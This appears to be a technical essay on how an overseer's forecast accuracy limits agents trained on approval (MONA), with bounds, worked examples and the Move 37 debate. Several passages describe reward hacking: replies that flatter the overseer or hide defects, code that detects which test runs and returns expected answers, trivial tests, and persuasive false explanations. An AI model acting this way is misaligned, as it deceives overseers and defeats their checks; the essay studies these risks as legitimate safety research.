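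Later work extended the bound to agents with objectives other than maximizing an average. *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) covers tasks in which the agent guards against the worst outcome. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) replaces the average over next states with a general measure of risk and obtains the same factor, 2γ/(1−γ).

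### Errors in rewards, predictions and optimization

Most causes of forecast error add to ε. If the immediate rewards the agent uses are also wrong, by up to α, an action's score can be off by α + γε_V. Singh and Yee's bound then becomes (2γε_V + 2α)/(1−γ). For a MONA agent, α includes the excess reward the environment records for a one-step hack.

Overseers can also misjudge where an action leads. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots, 2020) studies robot controllers that plan with an inaccurate model of their surroundings. For a controller that looks one step ahead, its bound contains Singh and Yee's terms for errors in values and rewards, plus a term for errors in the predicted next state. That term is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest state values. If the best and worst outcomes of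 a step differ by 10 points and the overseer misjudges the chance of the worst by one percentage point, the forecast is off by up to 0.1 points before discounting. This is ten times the error that made the agent lose everything in the one-state task.

Imperfect optimization affects the bound differently. Training may leave the agent with an action whose forecast is slightly below the highest one, say by up to δ. In the chain of inequalities for a single choice, Q̂(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, a*) then becomes Q̂(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, a*) − δ, and the rest follows as before:

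V^π(s) ≥ V^μ(s) − (2ε + δ)/(1−γ)

The forecast error counts twice because it can raise one action's forecast and lower another's, while the shortfall in optimization counts once. At γ = 0.99, a shortfall of 0.005 per step adds up to a loss of 0.5. Two sets of lecture notes treat the two kinds of error separately. *Approximate Policy Iteration* sets one limit for the error in evaluating a policy and another for the error in improving it. *Approximate dynamic programming*, which follows work by Bertsekas, considers a policy that is nearly greedy over estimates of its own values. Its bound multiplies the error in the estimates by 2γ and the shortfall in the greedy step by 1.

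All of these limits have to hold in every state, which training can rarely ensure. A learning algorithm usually keeps only the average shortfall small over the states in its training data. Scherrer (2018), in *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, defines an approximately greedy policy in this weaker sense. His bounds for an algorithm that repeatedly takes full greedy steps then include an extra factor for how much more often the policies could reach some states than the training data covers them. That factor can be infinite if a policy can reach states that are missing from the data.

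### A lower bound for acting on an imperfect estimate

The one-state task shows that errors in action values can reduce performance by the full 2ε/(1−γ). It does not show the same for errors in state values, because both actions lead to the same state, so an error in its value cannot change which action ranks higher. For state values, Theorem 3.1 of Sun and colleagues states that for some task and some estimate within ε_V of the optimal values, the greedy agent's loss is at least of the order of γε_V/(1−γ).

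Their task has two endless rows of states. Values are costs, so lower is better. Each step from the upper row costs 0, and each step from the lower row costs 1. From any state, one action leads to the next state in the upper row and the other to the next state in the lower row. The agent starts in the upper row, and the best policy stays there at a cost of 0. The optimal cost-to-go is 0 in the upper row and 1 in the lower row, because moving up takes one step that costs 1.

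Now suppose that the estimate is slightly above 0.5 for every state in the upper row and slightly below 0.5 for every state in the lower row. It is wrong by just over 0.5 everywhere and puts the rows in the wrong order. The greedy agent moves to the lower row at once and stays there, at a total cost of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 this is 99, while the best policy's total cost is 0. As the errors shrink towards 0.5, the gap between the loss and Singh and Yee's upper bound, 2γε_V/(1−γ), shrinks to zero. Rawat describes that bound as a worst case that is not tight in general and cites tighter ones for tasks that satisfy smoothness assumptions. Sun and colleagues' example shows that no smaller constant holds for every task.

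Sun and colleagues conclude that AggreVaTe, which learns from an expert's cost-to-go, is subject to this lower bound when its estimates are imperfect. But the estimate in the example is not any expert's true cost-to-go. Every policy incurs a cost of 1 as soon as it acts in the lower row, so no policy has a cost-to-go below 1 there, whereas the estimate is just under 0.5. The agent does badly because the estimate understates the cost of entering the lower row.

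Now suppose instead that the expert plays as badly as possible, always moving to the lower row, but forecasts perfectly. At γ = 0.99 the expert's cost-to-go is 99 from the upper row and 100 from the lower. These numbers differ from the optimal values by 99 in every state, so Singh and Yee's bound would allow a loss of about 19,600. But they rank the rows correctly, so an agent that acts greedily on them stays in the upper row and incurs no cost. Since the forecasts are exact for the expert's policy, the bound γG + 2ε/(1−γ) applies with ε = 0 and limits the loss to γG, about 98. The expert's poor play enters this bound only once, whereas forecast errors can add to the agent's loss at every step.

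## How accurate the overseer's forecasts must be

Turning the bound around gives the accuracy that a task demands. Suppose that total reward runs from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and that the designer will accept an agent that does up to 0.05 worse than the overseer. In a task of T steps the agent can lose up to 2εT, so ε may be at most 0.025/T:

| Steps in the task | Largest ε allowed | Trials needed to measure a success rate that precisely |
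|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0025 | 40,000 |
| 100 | 0.00025 | 4 million |
| 1,000 | 0.000025 | 400 million |

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, each forecast is a probability of success. At 100 steps, every forecast must be accurate to within 0.025 percentage points. The last column gives the number of times the overseer would have to finish the task from the same point for the observed success rate to have a standard error of ε, assuming that rate is near one half. In a discounted task, 1/(1−γ) replaces T, so γ = 0.99 requires the same accuracy as 100 steps.

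The table describes a worst case, and no person forecasts the success of a large software project as precisely as it requires. The loss reaches 2εT only if, at every step, the forecasts for two actions err by the full ε in opposite directions and the actions' true values differ by 2ε, as in the one-state task. Much less accurate forecasts are often enough, and Farquhar and colleagues report from their experiments that "even noisy foresight can work well". The accuracy needed depends on which errors the overseer makes, and where.

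### Errors shared by every action in a state

Write e(s, a) for the error of a single forecast, Q̂(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a). If the agent picks action b although a* is truly the best, then Q̂(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, a*), and rearranging gives:

Q^μ(s, a*) − Q^μ(s, b) ≤ e(s, b) − e(s, a*)

Only the difference between two errors appears on the right, so an error shared by every forecast in a state cancels out. In the software project, the correct forecasts at A are 5 for the routine way and 2 for refactoring. If the overseer underestimates the client's payment by 3, the forecasts are 2 and −1, and the agent still takes the routine way. But if the forecast for the routine way is 1.5 too low and the forecast for refactoring is 1.5 too high, both are 3.5.

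The loss in one choice is therefore at most the *spread* of the errors in that state, the largest error minus the smallest. The spread cannot exceed 2ε and may be far smaller. For a task of 100 steps, the table's requirement amounts to a spread of at most 0.0005 in each state, even if the forecasts are all far too high or far too low. This favours overseers who compare the options side by side, because much of what they don't know, such as whether the client will cancel the project, affects all the options alike. The benefit disappears if a generous rater scores one action and a harsh rater scores the other, because their offsets differ.

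In *Performance Bounds for λ Policy Iteration*, Scherrer (2007) applies the same measure, which he calls the span, to errors in state values. The span is the largest error minus the smallest over all states, so it is zero if every state value is off by the same constant. A performance guarantee that requires only a small span is stronger than one that requires every error to be small, because small errors always have a small span, but errors with a small span can be large. An offset in state values is sure to leave the agent's choice unchanged only if it is the same in every state that the available actions lead to. If the overseer overvalues both B and C by 4, the agent's choice at A stays the same. If the overseer overvalues only C by 4, refactoring looks worth 6, and the agent refactors.

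Errors of scale do not cancel in MONA either, because the approval is added to a reward that has its own scale. Suppose the commuter driving home always forecasts half the minutes that remain. The high street then scores −10 − 10 = −20 and the ring road scores −14 − 6 = −20, so they tie, although the ring road is 4 minutes faster.

### Gaps between actions

The *action gap* is the difference in true value between the best and the second-best action in a state. If every forecast in the state is off by less than half the gap, the best action still has the highest forecast, so the agent still chooses it. In the software project, the gap at B is 2, so errors below 1 could not change the agent's choice there.

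Mistakes are thus possible only where some worse action comes within 2ε of the best one, and each mistake costs at most 2ε. Let N be the expected number of steps at which the agent faces such a near-tie. The floor under the agent's performance then rises from V^μ(s) − 2εT to:

V^π(s) ≥ V^μ(s) − 2εN

If only five decisions in a 100-step task are close, and the best action leads by more than 0.01 at each of the other 95, then ε can be as large as 0.005 while keeping the loss below 0.05. This is 20 times the limit in the table.

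Farahmand turned this observation into a theorem in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (2011) to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. In his illustration, an agent moves along a row of 500 states, with γ = 0.95. Value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly refines an estimate of the optimal action values, shrinks the largest error roughly in proportion to γ^k after k rounds. The loss of the greedy policy shrinks roughly as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 100 rounds reduce the error to about 0.6% of its starting size and the loss to less than 0.01%.

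His theorem assumes that the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c · t^ζ, for some constants c and ζ, where a larger ζ means that small gaps are rarer. The loss is then at most proportional to ε^(1+ζ). With ζ = 0, every task meets the condition, and the bound on the loss is proportional to ε as before. With ζ = 1, halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter. Farahmand proved this for tasks with two actions and for estimates of the optimal action values. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (Farahmand, Precup and colleagues, 2014) applies the same condition to the action values of any policy that an algorithm evaluates, which can include an overseer's policy μ.

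Suppose, for example, that the gaps at the decisions the agent meets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A fraction 2ε of them are small enough for the agent to make a mistake, and each mistake loses at most 2ε, so the total loss is at most (2ε)² · T. Keeping it below 0.05 requires an ε of about 0.035 for 10 steps, 0.011 for 100 and 0.0035 for 1,000. The permitted error is now inversely proportional to the square root of the task's length, and at 100 steps it is about 45 times the value in the table.

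Real tasks may or may not have such gaps. Gaps are large when one wrong step ruins the result, as in a proof or a database migration. A long task made up of many minor choices has small gaps, because no single choice changes the outcome much. If the gaps in a task of 100 steps are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, the permitted ε is about 0.0011. That is still four times the figure in the table, but it requires far more accuracy than most overseers could achieve.

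### States that the agent reaches

By the performance difference lemma, only errors in states that the agent visits can reduce its performance, but the limit ε applies to every state. In *Finite Time Bounds for Sampling Based Fitted Value Iteration* (2005), Szepesvári and Munos call good uniform accuracy over the whole state space "both unrealistic and unnecessary". Munos (2003) points out in *Error Bounds for Approximate Policy Iteration* that most methods for fitting a value function instead minimize a weighted average of squared errors, so he derived bounds in terms of such averages.

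An average depends on which states it covers. Let ν(s) be the share of state s in the data on which somebody trained or checked the forecasts, and d(s) its share among the states that the agent visits. The *concentrability coefficient* C is, in its simplest form, the largest ratio d(s)/ν(s) over all states. The agent's visits can weight any error at most C times as heavily as the data did, so:

average error where the agent goes ≤ C · average error in the data

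If the agent visits states in the same proportions as the data, C is 1. It is large when the agent spends much of its time in states that are rare in the data, and infinite when the agent reaches a state that is not in the data.

Suppose 1% of the decisions in an overseer's track record concern an old part of the codebase, while the trained agent makes 20% of its decisions there. Then C is 20. If the spread of the errors averages 0.0005 over the track record, an agent with the same mix of work as the track record would lose at most 0.05 in 100 steps. With C = 20, the limit is 1, the whole range from the worst outcome to the best. The loss can reach this limit if all the errors are in the old code, because their spread there is then 0.05 and the agent makes 20 of its 100 decisions there.

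Published definitions are stricter because they have to hold before anyone knows what the agent will do. Farahmand's version compares the data with the states an agent could be in after one step, two steps and so on, under the policy that maximizes the discounted sum of the largest ratios. Munos used a simpler coefficient, which divides the highest probability of moving to a state in one step by that state's share of the data. If the data cover N states evenly, this coefficient ranges from 1, when every action is equally likely to lead to any state, to N, when some action is certain to lead to one particular state.

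Predictable tasks therefore have the worst coefficients. In his paper on policy search, Scherrer calls it a severe limitation that the coefficient can be infinite when the task is deterministic. His example is a starting state with infinitely many actions, each leading to a different state. No dataset can give all of those states a fixed minimum share. An agent that writes text is in a similar position, since each word leads with certainty to a new state, the text so far, and almost none of those texts will be in any dataset. For such an agent, a coefficient over individual states is of little use to a designer, and the forecasts have to generalize from similar texts.

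The largest ratio can also exaggerate the danger. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Munos and Szepesvári, 2010) replaces it with the root mean square of the ratio, averaged over the data. In the paper's example, an agent starts near the middle of a row of 1,000 states and drifts to one end, while the data cover the row evenly. The largest ratio grows to about 1,000, but the root mean square grows only to about 32.

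For the old codebase, the root mean square is about 2.2 instead of 20. This factor multiplies the root mean square of the errors, which gives more weight to large errors. The limit on the loss over 100 steps falls from 1 to about 0.11 if the errors have the same spread of 0.0005 everywhere, but it stays at about 1 if they are all in the old code. The newer coefficient helps most when the overseer's accuracy is fairly even across the kinds of work in the data.

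A designer who already has a trained agent can avoid the problem by checking the forecasts in states drawn from the agent's own runs, which makes C equal to 1. AggreVaTe collects its training examples this way. But further training changes which states the agent visits, so the designer has to repeat the check. Before any training, the designer has to guess which states the agent will visit. Scherrer shows that the guarantee for Kakade and Langford's method, which gradually mixes a new policy into the old one, depends only on how well the data cover the states an optimal policy would visit. He thinks a good domain expert should be able to estimate which states those are.

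### Random errors in a choice between two actions

The limits so far assume the worst combination of errors for the agent. Suppose instead that the errors are random. An agent chooses between two actions whose true values differ by g, and each forecast has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. These errors can be arbitrarily large, so the bound with ε does not apply, but the expected loss is easy to calculate.

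The agent picks the worse action if its error exceeds the better action's error by more than g. The difference between the two errors is also normally distributed, with standard deviation σ√2. The probability of a mistake is therefore Φ(−g/(σ√2)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A mistake costs g, so:

expected loss per decision = g · Φ(−g/(σ√2))

For σ = 0.05, an error that would be 200 times too large for a task of 100 steps if it were the ε in the table, the formula gives:

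| Gap g | Chance of a mistake | Expected loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.0044 |
| 0.05 | 24% | 0.0120 |
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.0079 |
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 0.0005 |

In each of two example tasks, the agent's earlier choices don't affect which decisions it faces later. The first task has five decisions, each with a gap of 0.1, and the agent loses about 0.04 in total, which is within the tolerance of 0.05. The second has a hundred decisions, each with a gap of 0.01, and the agent loses about 0.44. Choosing by coin toss would lose 0.5 in the second task, so the forecasts barely help there. The second task has twice as much at stake, but that explains only part of the difference. With fifty such decisions, which would put the same total at stake as the first task, the agent would still lose about 0.22.

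The expected loss per decision is small when the gap is tiny, because a mistake then loses little, and when the gap is wide, because mistakes are then rare. It is largest, at about 0.24σ, when the gap is about as large as σ. Over 100 decisions, an overseer with σ = 0.002 would therefore keep the expected loss below 0.05 whatever the gaps were. Random errors can thus be about eight times as large as the table's ε, but doubling the number of decisions still halves the permitted size.

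Averaging reduces random errors. If training uses the mean of n independent ratings of each action, σ falls by a factor of √n. With 25 ratings σ is 0.01, and the loss over the hundred small decisions falls from 0.44 to 0.24. Reducing the loss to 0.05 takes about 135 ratings of each action. But independent ratings are hard to get. If a panel habitually undervalues documentation, averaging 135 of its ratings will not remove that error.

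Errors common to both actions' forecasts don't affect the choice between them. If the correlation between the two errors is 0.9, the standard deviation of their difference falls from 0.071 to 0.022. Maximizing the forecasts then loses almost no value on the five large decisions. It still loses about 0.33 in total on the hundred small ones, because even the reduced standard deviation is more than twice the gap between the two actions' values.

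### Choosing among many candidates

In a choice between two actions, it makes little difference which one the overseer misjudges. With many candidates, overestimates become the main danger. The loss is at most e(s, b) − e(s, a*), the error at the chosen action b minus the error at the best action a*. The task determines the best action regardless of the forecasts, so the error there is likely to be typical. The chosen action is the one with the highest forecast, which it can get by being good or by being overrated.

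Suppose one action is worth 0.5 and the overseer forecasts its value exactly. The alternatives are all worth 0.4, and their forecasts have independent errors with σ = 0.05. A single alternative has about a 2.3% chance of looking better than the good action. The chance that at least one does is 21% with 10 alternatives and 90% with 100. The expected loss rises from 0.002 to 0.021 and then to 0.09, although the overseer is no less accurate about each alternative. The average error over all candidates would not show this increase.

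An agent that searches more widely during training needs a better overseer. Among thousands of possible replies, a few may flatter the overseer or hide a defect, leading the overseer to forecast their value too high. Training will find these replies because it favors high forecasts, and the result is a one-step reward hack.

The overseer can concentrate effort on the leading candidates. Suppose they rate every alternative that beats the good action a second time and keep the lower of the two scores. A worse alternative then has to be overrated twice to win, and with 100 alternatives the probability of a wrong choice falls from 90% to about 5%. This works only if the errors in the second rating are independent of those in the first, which may well not hold if, for example, a reply gets a high score by flattering the reviewer.

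Underestimates also matter when only one action is good. If the overseer scores that action below another, the agent won't choose it, even if the forecasts for the other actions are accurate. When several actions are almost equally good, underestimating one of them does little harm.

### What to measure in an overseer

The average error of an overseer's forecasts is easy to report but predicts the agent's performance poorly. It includes errors shared by every action, which cancel when the agent compares actions, and it gives an error that changes no choice the same weight as one that ruins the task. The share of decisions that the overseer ranks correctly is unaffected by shared errors, but it still counts all ranking mistakes equally, regardless of how much they harm performance.

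Suppose a task has five decisions with a gap of 0.1 and 95 with a gap of 0.001. An overseer who gets only the five large-gap decisions wrong ranks 95% of the decisions correctly, but the agent loses 0.5. If the overseer instead gets only 40 of the small-gap decisions wrong, its accuracy falls to 60%, but the agent loses just 0.04.

Farahmand and colleagues faced the same problem when training a classifier to pick actions. They warn that counting every mistake equally can lead to surprisingly bad policies, especially if the classifier cannot reproduce the greedy policy everywhere. They weight each mistake by the estimated action gap, so that the classifier follows the greedy policy closely where a wrong choice would lose a lot of value.

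The corresponding measure for an overseer is how much true value the agent gives up by following the forecasts. Let R be the average, over the states that the trained agent visits, of max_a Q^μ(s, a) − Q^μ(s, π(s)). As before, let Ā be the average of the best available advantage over the same states. In a task of T undiscounted steps, the performance difference lemma then gives an exact result:

V^π(s₀) − V^μ(s₀) = T · (Ā − R)

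The agent beats the overseer exactly when R is smaller than Ā. Suppose the overseer, when acting, picks the worse action half the time in the task with a hundred decisions and a gap of 0.01. Then Ā is 0.005, and with σ = 0.05, R is about 0.0044, so the agent beats the overseer by only about 0.06 in total.

To estimate R, an evaluator can stop the trained agent at random points in its work and try the chosen action along with a few strong alternatives, including some that the overseer rated low. The overseer then finishes the task several times from each action. If each run ends in success or failure and the success rates are near one half, about 200 runs per action measure the difference between two actions with a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to detect a gap of 0.1. Smaller gaps matter less but take more runs to measure. A gap of 0.01 takes about 20,000 runs per action for the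 same relative precision.

Many tasks cannot be replayed even once. For these, an evaluator can compare the overseer's forecasts with those of a better-informed panel, although this misses any error the panel shares with the overseer. When a task can be replayed, the replays produce observed outcomes, which MONA keeps out of the overseer's approval. These outcomes can help a designer decide whether an overseer is good enough, but if the overseer adjusts the scores to match them, the agent is again training on consequences that nobody foresaw.

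## Why performance is limited by the overseer's foresight

An agent that maximizes an overseer's forecasts can act better than the overseer, because judging an action is often easier than finding it. But training ranks the agent's actions only by those forecasts, so the agent earns no reward for acting on knowledge that they leave out.

### Judging an action and finding it

In most tasks a person thinks of only a few options, while an agent in training can try many.

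Suppose the quality of the available actions follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An overseer working alone thinks of 3 actions and takes the one they judge best. The agent tries 100 and learns to take the one that the same overseer rates highest. Let m_n be the expected quality of the best of n actions, and let ρ be the correlation between the overseer's ratings and true quality. If the rating errors are also normal and independent, then:

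expected quality of the chosen action = ρ · m_n

| Actions tried | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the overseer gets 0.42 alone and 1.25 through the agent, although their judgement is equally good. However, wider search is a poor substitute for better judgement. With the same correlation, an agent would have to try about two million actions to match the 2.51 that a perfect judge gets from 100. At ρ = 0, the ratings are unrelated to quality, so no amount of search helps.

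The formula assumes normal distributions. If extreme overestimates are more common than extremely good actions, a wider search can make the result worse.

### Knowledge that earns no reward

Suppose the software project has a third option at A, replacing an old library. This leads to a state where the overseer would ship at once, and shipping there is worth 9. The agent has learned this from thousands of similar projects, but the overseer has not seen them and forecasts only 4 for replacing the library. The overseer forecasts 5 for the routine way, so the agent takes it, tests at B and gets 7.

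An agent that knew nothing about libraries would do the same, because training scores the replacement at 4 and the routine way at 5 regardless of what the agent knows. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the knowledge would help, because the reward of 9 would reinforce the replacement.

Christiano wrote that the quality of an approval-directed agent's decisions cannot exceed the minimum of the agent's ability and the overseer's, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both. The agent has to find the action and expect a high rating for it, and the overseer has to be willing to give that rating. If the agent can predict every rating perfectly, only the overseer's ability matters, and the agent does what the overseer would tell it to do. If the agent is smarter than the overseer expects, some of its intelligence goes unused.

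In this argument, the overseer's ability must mean the ability to rate actions after long consideration. If it meant the ability to act, the argument would contradict the policy improvement theorem, since the overseer in the original software project earns 5 and the agent earns 7. The minimum describes a single action better than it describes average performance. In the model with normal distributions, the two abilities multiply, so each can partly make up for the other. For example, an agent that tries 14 actions at ρ = 0.5 does about as well as one that tries 3 at ρ = 1.

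Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, considers how much this limit would reduce a very capable AI's performance. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is Christiano's proposal for training approval-directed agents. Byrnes doubts that it would work well but thinks such agents may still be a good idea.) He imagines an AI that is supposed to invent futuristic nanotechnology and considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The human supervisor doesn't know what the phrase means, so they can't judge the plan. Byrnes counts this as an alignment tax, a loss of capability that developers accept in exchange for safety.

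He also points out that such an AI might need billions or trillions of plan evaluations, far more than people could supply. A learned model of the supervisor would have to do most of the evaluations. The AI would then be limited by the model's foresight, which may be worse than the supervisor's.

### Forecast error and weak continuation

The agent misses both the library and the refactoring, but for different reasons. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of an action when an optimal policy acts afterwards. The amount by which a forecast understates it has two parts:

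Q*(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) = [ Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) ] + [ Q^μ(s, a) − Q̂(s, a) ]

The first bracket is the value that the overseer's later choices would lose. The second is the error in forecasting what the overseer's later choices would achieve. At A, the numbers are these:

| Action at A | Q* | Q^μ | Q̂ | Lost to weak continuation | Lost to forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 7 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
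| Refactor | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Replace library | 9 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

If the overseer learned what the agent knows about libraries, the forecast for replacing it would rise to 9, and the agent would choose the replacement and earn 9. The agent's 7 is 3 points below the best possible 10, so forecast error accounts for 2 of those points and the weak continuation for 1.

More information would not raise the forecast for refactoring, because 2 is already correct for an overseer who would abandon the work at C. Yet if the same overseer were asked to compare the options at C, they would forecast 10 for continuing and 2 for abandoning, and would recommend continuing. When they act, they abandon the work out of habit, and a forecast for their own policy has to account for that habit. If the forecast at A assumed that the overseer's recommendation would decide what happens at C, refactoring would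 score 10. That forecast would be for an improved policy, so using it amounts to a second round of policy improvement.

The agent's choice depends on how much more value the weak continuation loses after one action than after another. Refactoring loses 6 more than the routine way, enough to reverse its lead of 3 in optimal value. If the overseer's later mistakes lowered the value of every option by the same amount, the agent could still choose perfectly. An overseer who plays badly but forecasts exactly can therefore sometimes train an optimal agent.

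The loss in performance grows quickly when a plan needs several unusual steps. Suppose a plan is worth 10 if somebody completes all four of its steps and nothing otherwise, while ordinary work is worth 3. The overseer would carry out each unusual step with probability one half. After the first step three remain, so an exact forecast for taking it is 10 · (1/2)³ = 1.25. This is less than 3, so the agent does the ordinary work and never starts the plan. If someone else had already completed the first two steps, the forecast for the third would be 5, and the agent would finish the plan.

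If the overseer can instead give up at any point and still earn 3 from ordinary work, the forecast for the first step is about 3.9, so the agent starts the plan and completes it. An overseer who is bad at continuing plans therefore holds the agent back most on plans where stopping halfway loses a lot. This includes multi-step reward hacks, whose first step gets a low forecast if the overseer would be unlikely to complete the hack and would lose something by stopping.

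### The dispute over Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that it became the standard example of a machine finding something experts had missed. The MONA paper and Daniel Filan disagree about whether an agent that depends on human forecasts could have learned that move.

Farquhar and colleagues think it would be "difficult, if not impossible" for an agent to learn one of AlphaGo's moves from a human overseer's forecasts. In their account, the move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognized its brilliance only after the game. A human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was, and so would have given it too low a forecast. AlphaGo could learn such moves because its training used the results of complete games.

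Filan, who follows computer Go closely, disputed this account when he interviewed MONA co-author David Lindner in June 2025. He had watched the video of the game. Lee was away from the table when AlphaGo played the move, and when he returned, he thought hard about it rather than treating it as a mistake to exploit. The commentators found the move unusual but seemed to understand it once they saw it. Filan doubted that a 5-dan amateur, a strong player but far below professional level, would have valued the move highly, but he thought a top professional of the time might have.

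These reactions are better evidence than the praise after the game, because players had by then seen how the game continued, and a MONA overseer has to rate the move without that information. But the agent learns a move only if the overseer forecasts a higher value for it than for every alternative. Filan conceded that the people watching did not see why Move 37 should be the best move and remained somewhat sceptical. Their reactions suggest that experts did not greatly undervalue the move, though their forecasts may still have been too low for an agent to learn it.

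The value of a move also depends on who plays the rest of the game. Even a human who forecasts exactly how their own game would go after AlphaGo's Move 37 may give it a low value, if they would not find the later moves that make it work. They could rank it higher by assuming that AlphaGo plays the rest of the game, but they would then have to predict how a much stronger player would use the position.

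Filan thought some of the new opening moves that Go programs discovered would be better examples of the limit. A human may see no merit in one of these moves until they play the position forward and find that their planned replies fail. Playing about ten moves forward is often enough, in a game that typically lasts around 200. Looking that far ahead would make many surprising moves learnable, whether the overseer does it while rating or the agent does it during training.

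Lindner still expected a human expert's value function to rate Move 37 low because it was so unlike human play. But he suggested that a team of experts could debate the move at length, and given Filan's account of the game, he found it plausible that an agent could then learn it. He accepted that some exceptionally good moves would remain out of reach, but thought that an agent trained on good forecasts could still reach a "significantly superhuman level" because people are much better at evaluating moves than at inventing brilliant ones.

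He gave the same reason for optimism about research. When he advises students, he often recognizes a proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself. An agent that learned from his ratings of proposals might therefore do much better research than he does, and better researchers could supply better ratings. Lindner did not claim that such an agent would match the best that outcome-based training could achieve with a well-specified reward.

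This argument applies more to some fields than others. A reader commenting on Byrnes's post contrasted mathematics, where checking a result is easier than producing it, with philosophy and long-term strategy, where other people find the work much harder to judge. Another reader objected that a strategy can be tested objectively by whether it achieves its goals. But an overseer who must rate each step without seeing the outcome can't use that test.

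Neither Filan nor Lindner could point to a Go agent trained this way. Filan proposed training one on a 5-dan player's value function and measuring how much stronger than 5-dan it became. Lindner called this a great proposal. Unlike the recording of one famous game, the result would show how much an agent can gain from a given level of foresight.

In Go, failing to learn Move 37 would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) notes that tasks such as software engineering and running a business do not come with a reward function. If an agent in such a task gets a high reward through a strategy that nobody understands, the strategy may be brilliant, or the reward may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues do not assume that people can tell which. To avoid learning harmful strategies that people don't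 understand, their method also gives up the very good ones.

### Luck, ties and immediate rewards

An agent can do better with inaccurate forecasts than with exact ones if the errors happen to favor better actions. Suppose every forecast in the original software project, without the library, has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. The agent then refactors about 24% of the time and almost always continues at C. It earns about 7.2 on average, slightly more than the 7 it would earn with exact forecasts. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it earns about 6.9 on average.

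Errors can help here because the exact forecasts at A are higher for the worse route. The error that leads the agent to refactor compensates for the overseer's habit of abandoning the work. But someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell this state from one where the same error would do harm, so a designer cannot rely on errors to help.

When two actions have the same forecast, training does not favour either one, so the agent's choice depends on its existing tendencies. Lindner and Filan discussed a case from the MONA experiments in which an agent writes tests for a program and then writes code that has to pass them. If the overseer rated only the correctness of the tests, trivial tests would score as well as thorough ones. Lindner expected the model to keep writing reasonable tests anyway, because it starts with that tendency and training would not discourage it. Filan replied that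 trivial tests are also the shortest and simplest to write, so the model might be inclined to write those instead.

When the overseer's forecasts are tied, the agent can use knowledge that the overseer lacks, but training does not reward it for doing so. If two libraries have equal forecasts, an agent that already tends to choose the reliable one can keep doing so, but training will not correct an agent that tends to choose the other.

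Immediate rewards overcome this limit more reliably because the overseer does not have to forecast them. If the client paid the 9 as soon as the agent replaced the library, the immediate reward r^I would include the payment, and the agent would learn to replace the library regardless of what the overseer had expected. In the test-writing experiment, the reward for the code depends mainly on how many tests it passes, so the agent can learn programming techniques that no overseer would have recognized as useful.

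When r^I rewards the value an action shows within the current step, the overseer's foresight limits only the part that arrives later. In a task where every action shows its full value at once, the agent needs no forecasts. But r^I also rewards undesired behaviour within the step. Farquhar and colleagues describe code that checks which test is running and returns the expected answer, which they discouraged with a penalty on long programs.

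### Speed and scale

An agent may also achieve more than its overseer by working faster. If it takes the same actions in a thousandth of the time, it can finish a thousand projects while the overseer finishes one. The overseer's foresight still limits how well the agent does each project, because the overseer's forecasts determine the agent's actions.

Speed can also make new actions possible. A developer overseeing an agent would never have time to read 40,000 log files before changing a program, but can easily foresee that reading them would help. The developer therefore forecasts a high value for this action, and an agent that can carry it out in a few minutes will learn to do so.

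Plans that need speed at later steps are harder to learn. Suppose a new database design is useful only after someone has edited 2,000 files. If the overseer assumes that they will do the editing themselves, their forecast will be low, because they would give up after the first fifty files. If they assume that the agent will do it, the forecast can be high, but they then need to know how reliably the agent edits files. The second, looser assumption lets the agent use its speed across several steps, but removes the guarantee that it will do at least as well as the overseer.

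### Raising the overseer's foresight

An agent can sometimes improve the overseer's forecasts by sharing what it knows. Farquhar and colleagues allow the agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer assigns the approval. In the library example, the agent could present the results of 200 similar projects in which a replacement was worthwhile. If the overseer checks them and raises the forecast from 4 to 8, the agent will learn to replace the library. The forecasts still determine what the agent does, but they now reflect information that only the agent had before.

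The agent can improve the overseer's forecasts by explaining its proposed actions, but only with knowledge that the overseer can check. Training rewards an explanation for raising the forecast, so a persuasive false explanation gets as much reward as a true one. Farquhar and colleagues accept that explanations can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the agent can propose an action and argue for it in the same step.

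A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested addressing the nanotechnology example by rewarding the AI when a simulated human understands its explanations. The commenter argued that the AI did not start out with its strange concept, so either the concept is nonsense and the human should reject the plan, or the AI built it from other concepts that are hopefully easier to understand. In that case, the human could follow the same steps and repeat the experiments along the way.

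Some knowledge may not break down into steps like this. After thousands of projects, an agent may be able to predict which clients will pay for a faster program without being able to give a verifiable reason. An overseer can still raise its forecast if the agent's similar predictions have proved right. But the overseer is then trusting recorded outcomes instead of understanding the action, and if the earlier predictions came true because of a reward hack, the record will give it reason to raise its forecast for the next hack too.

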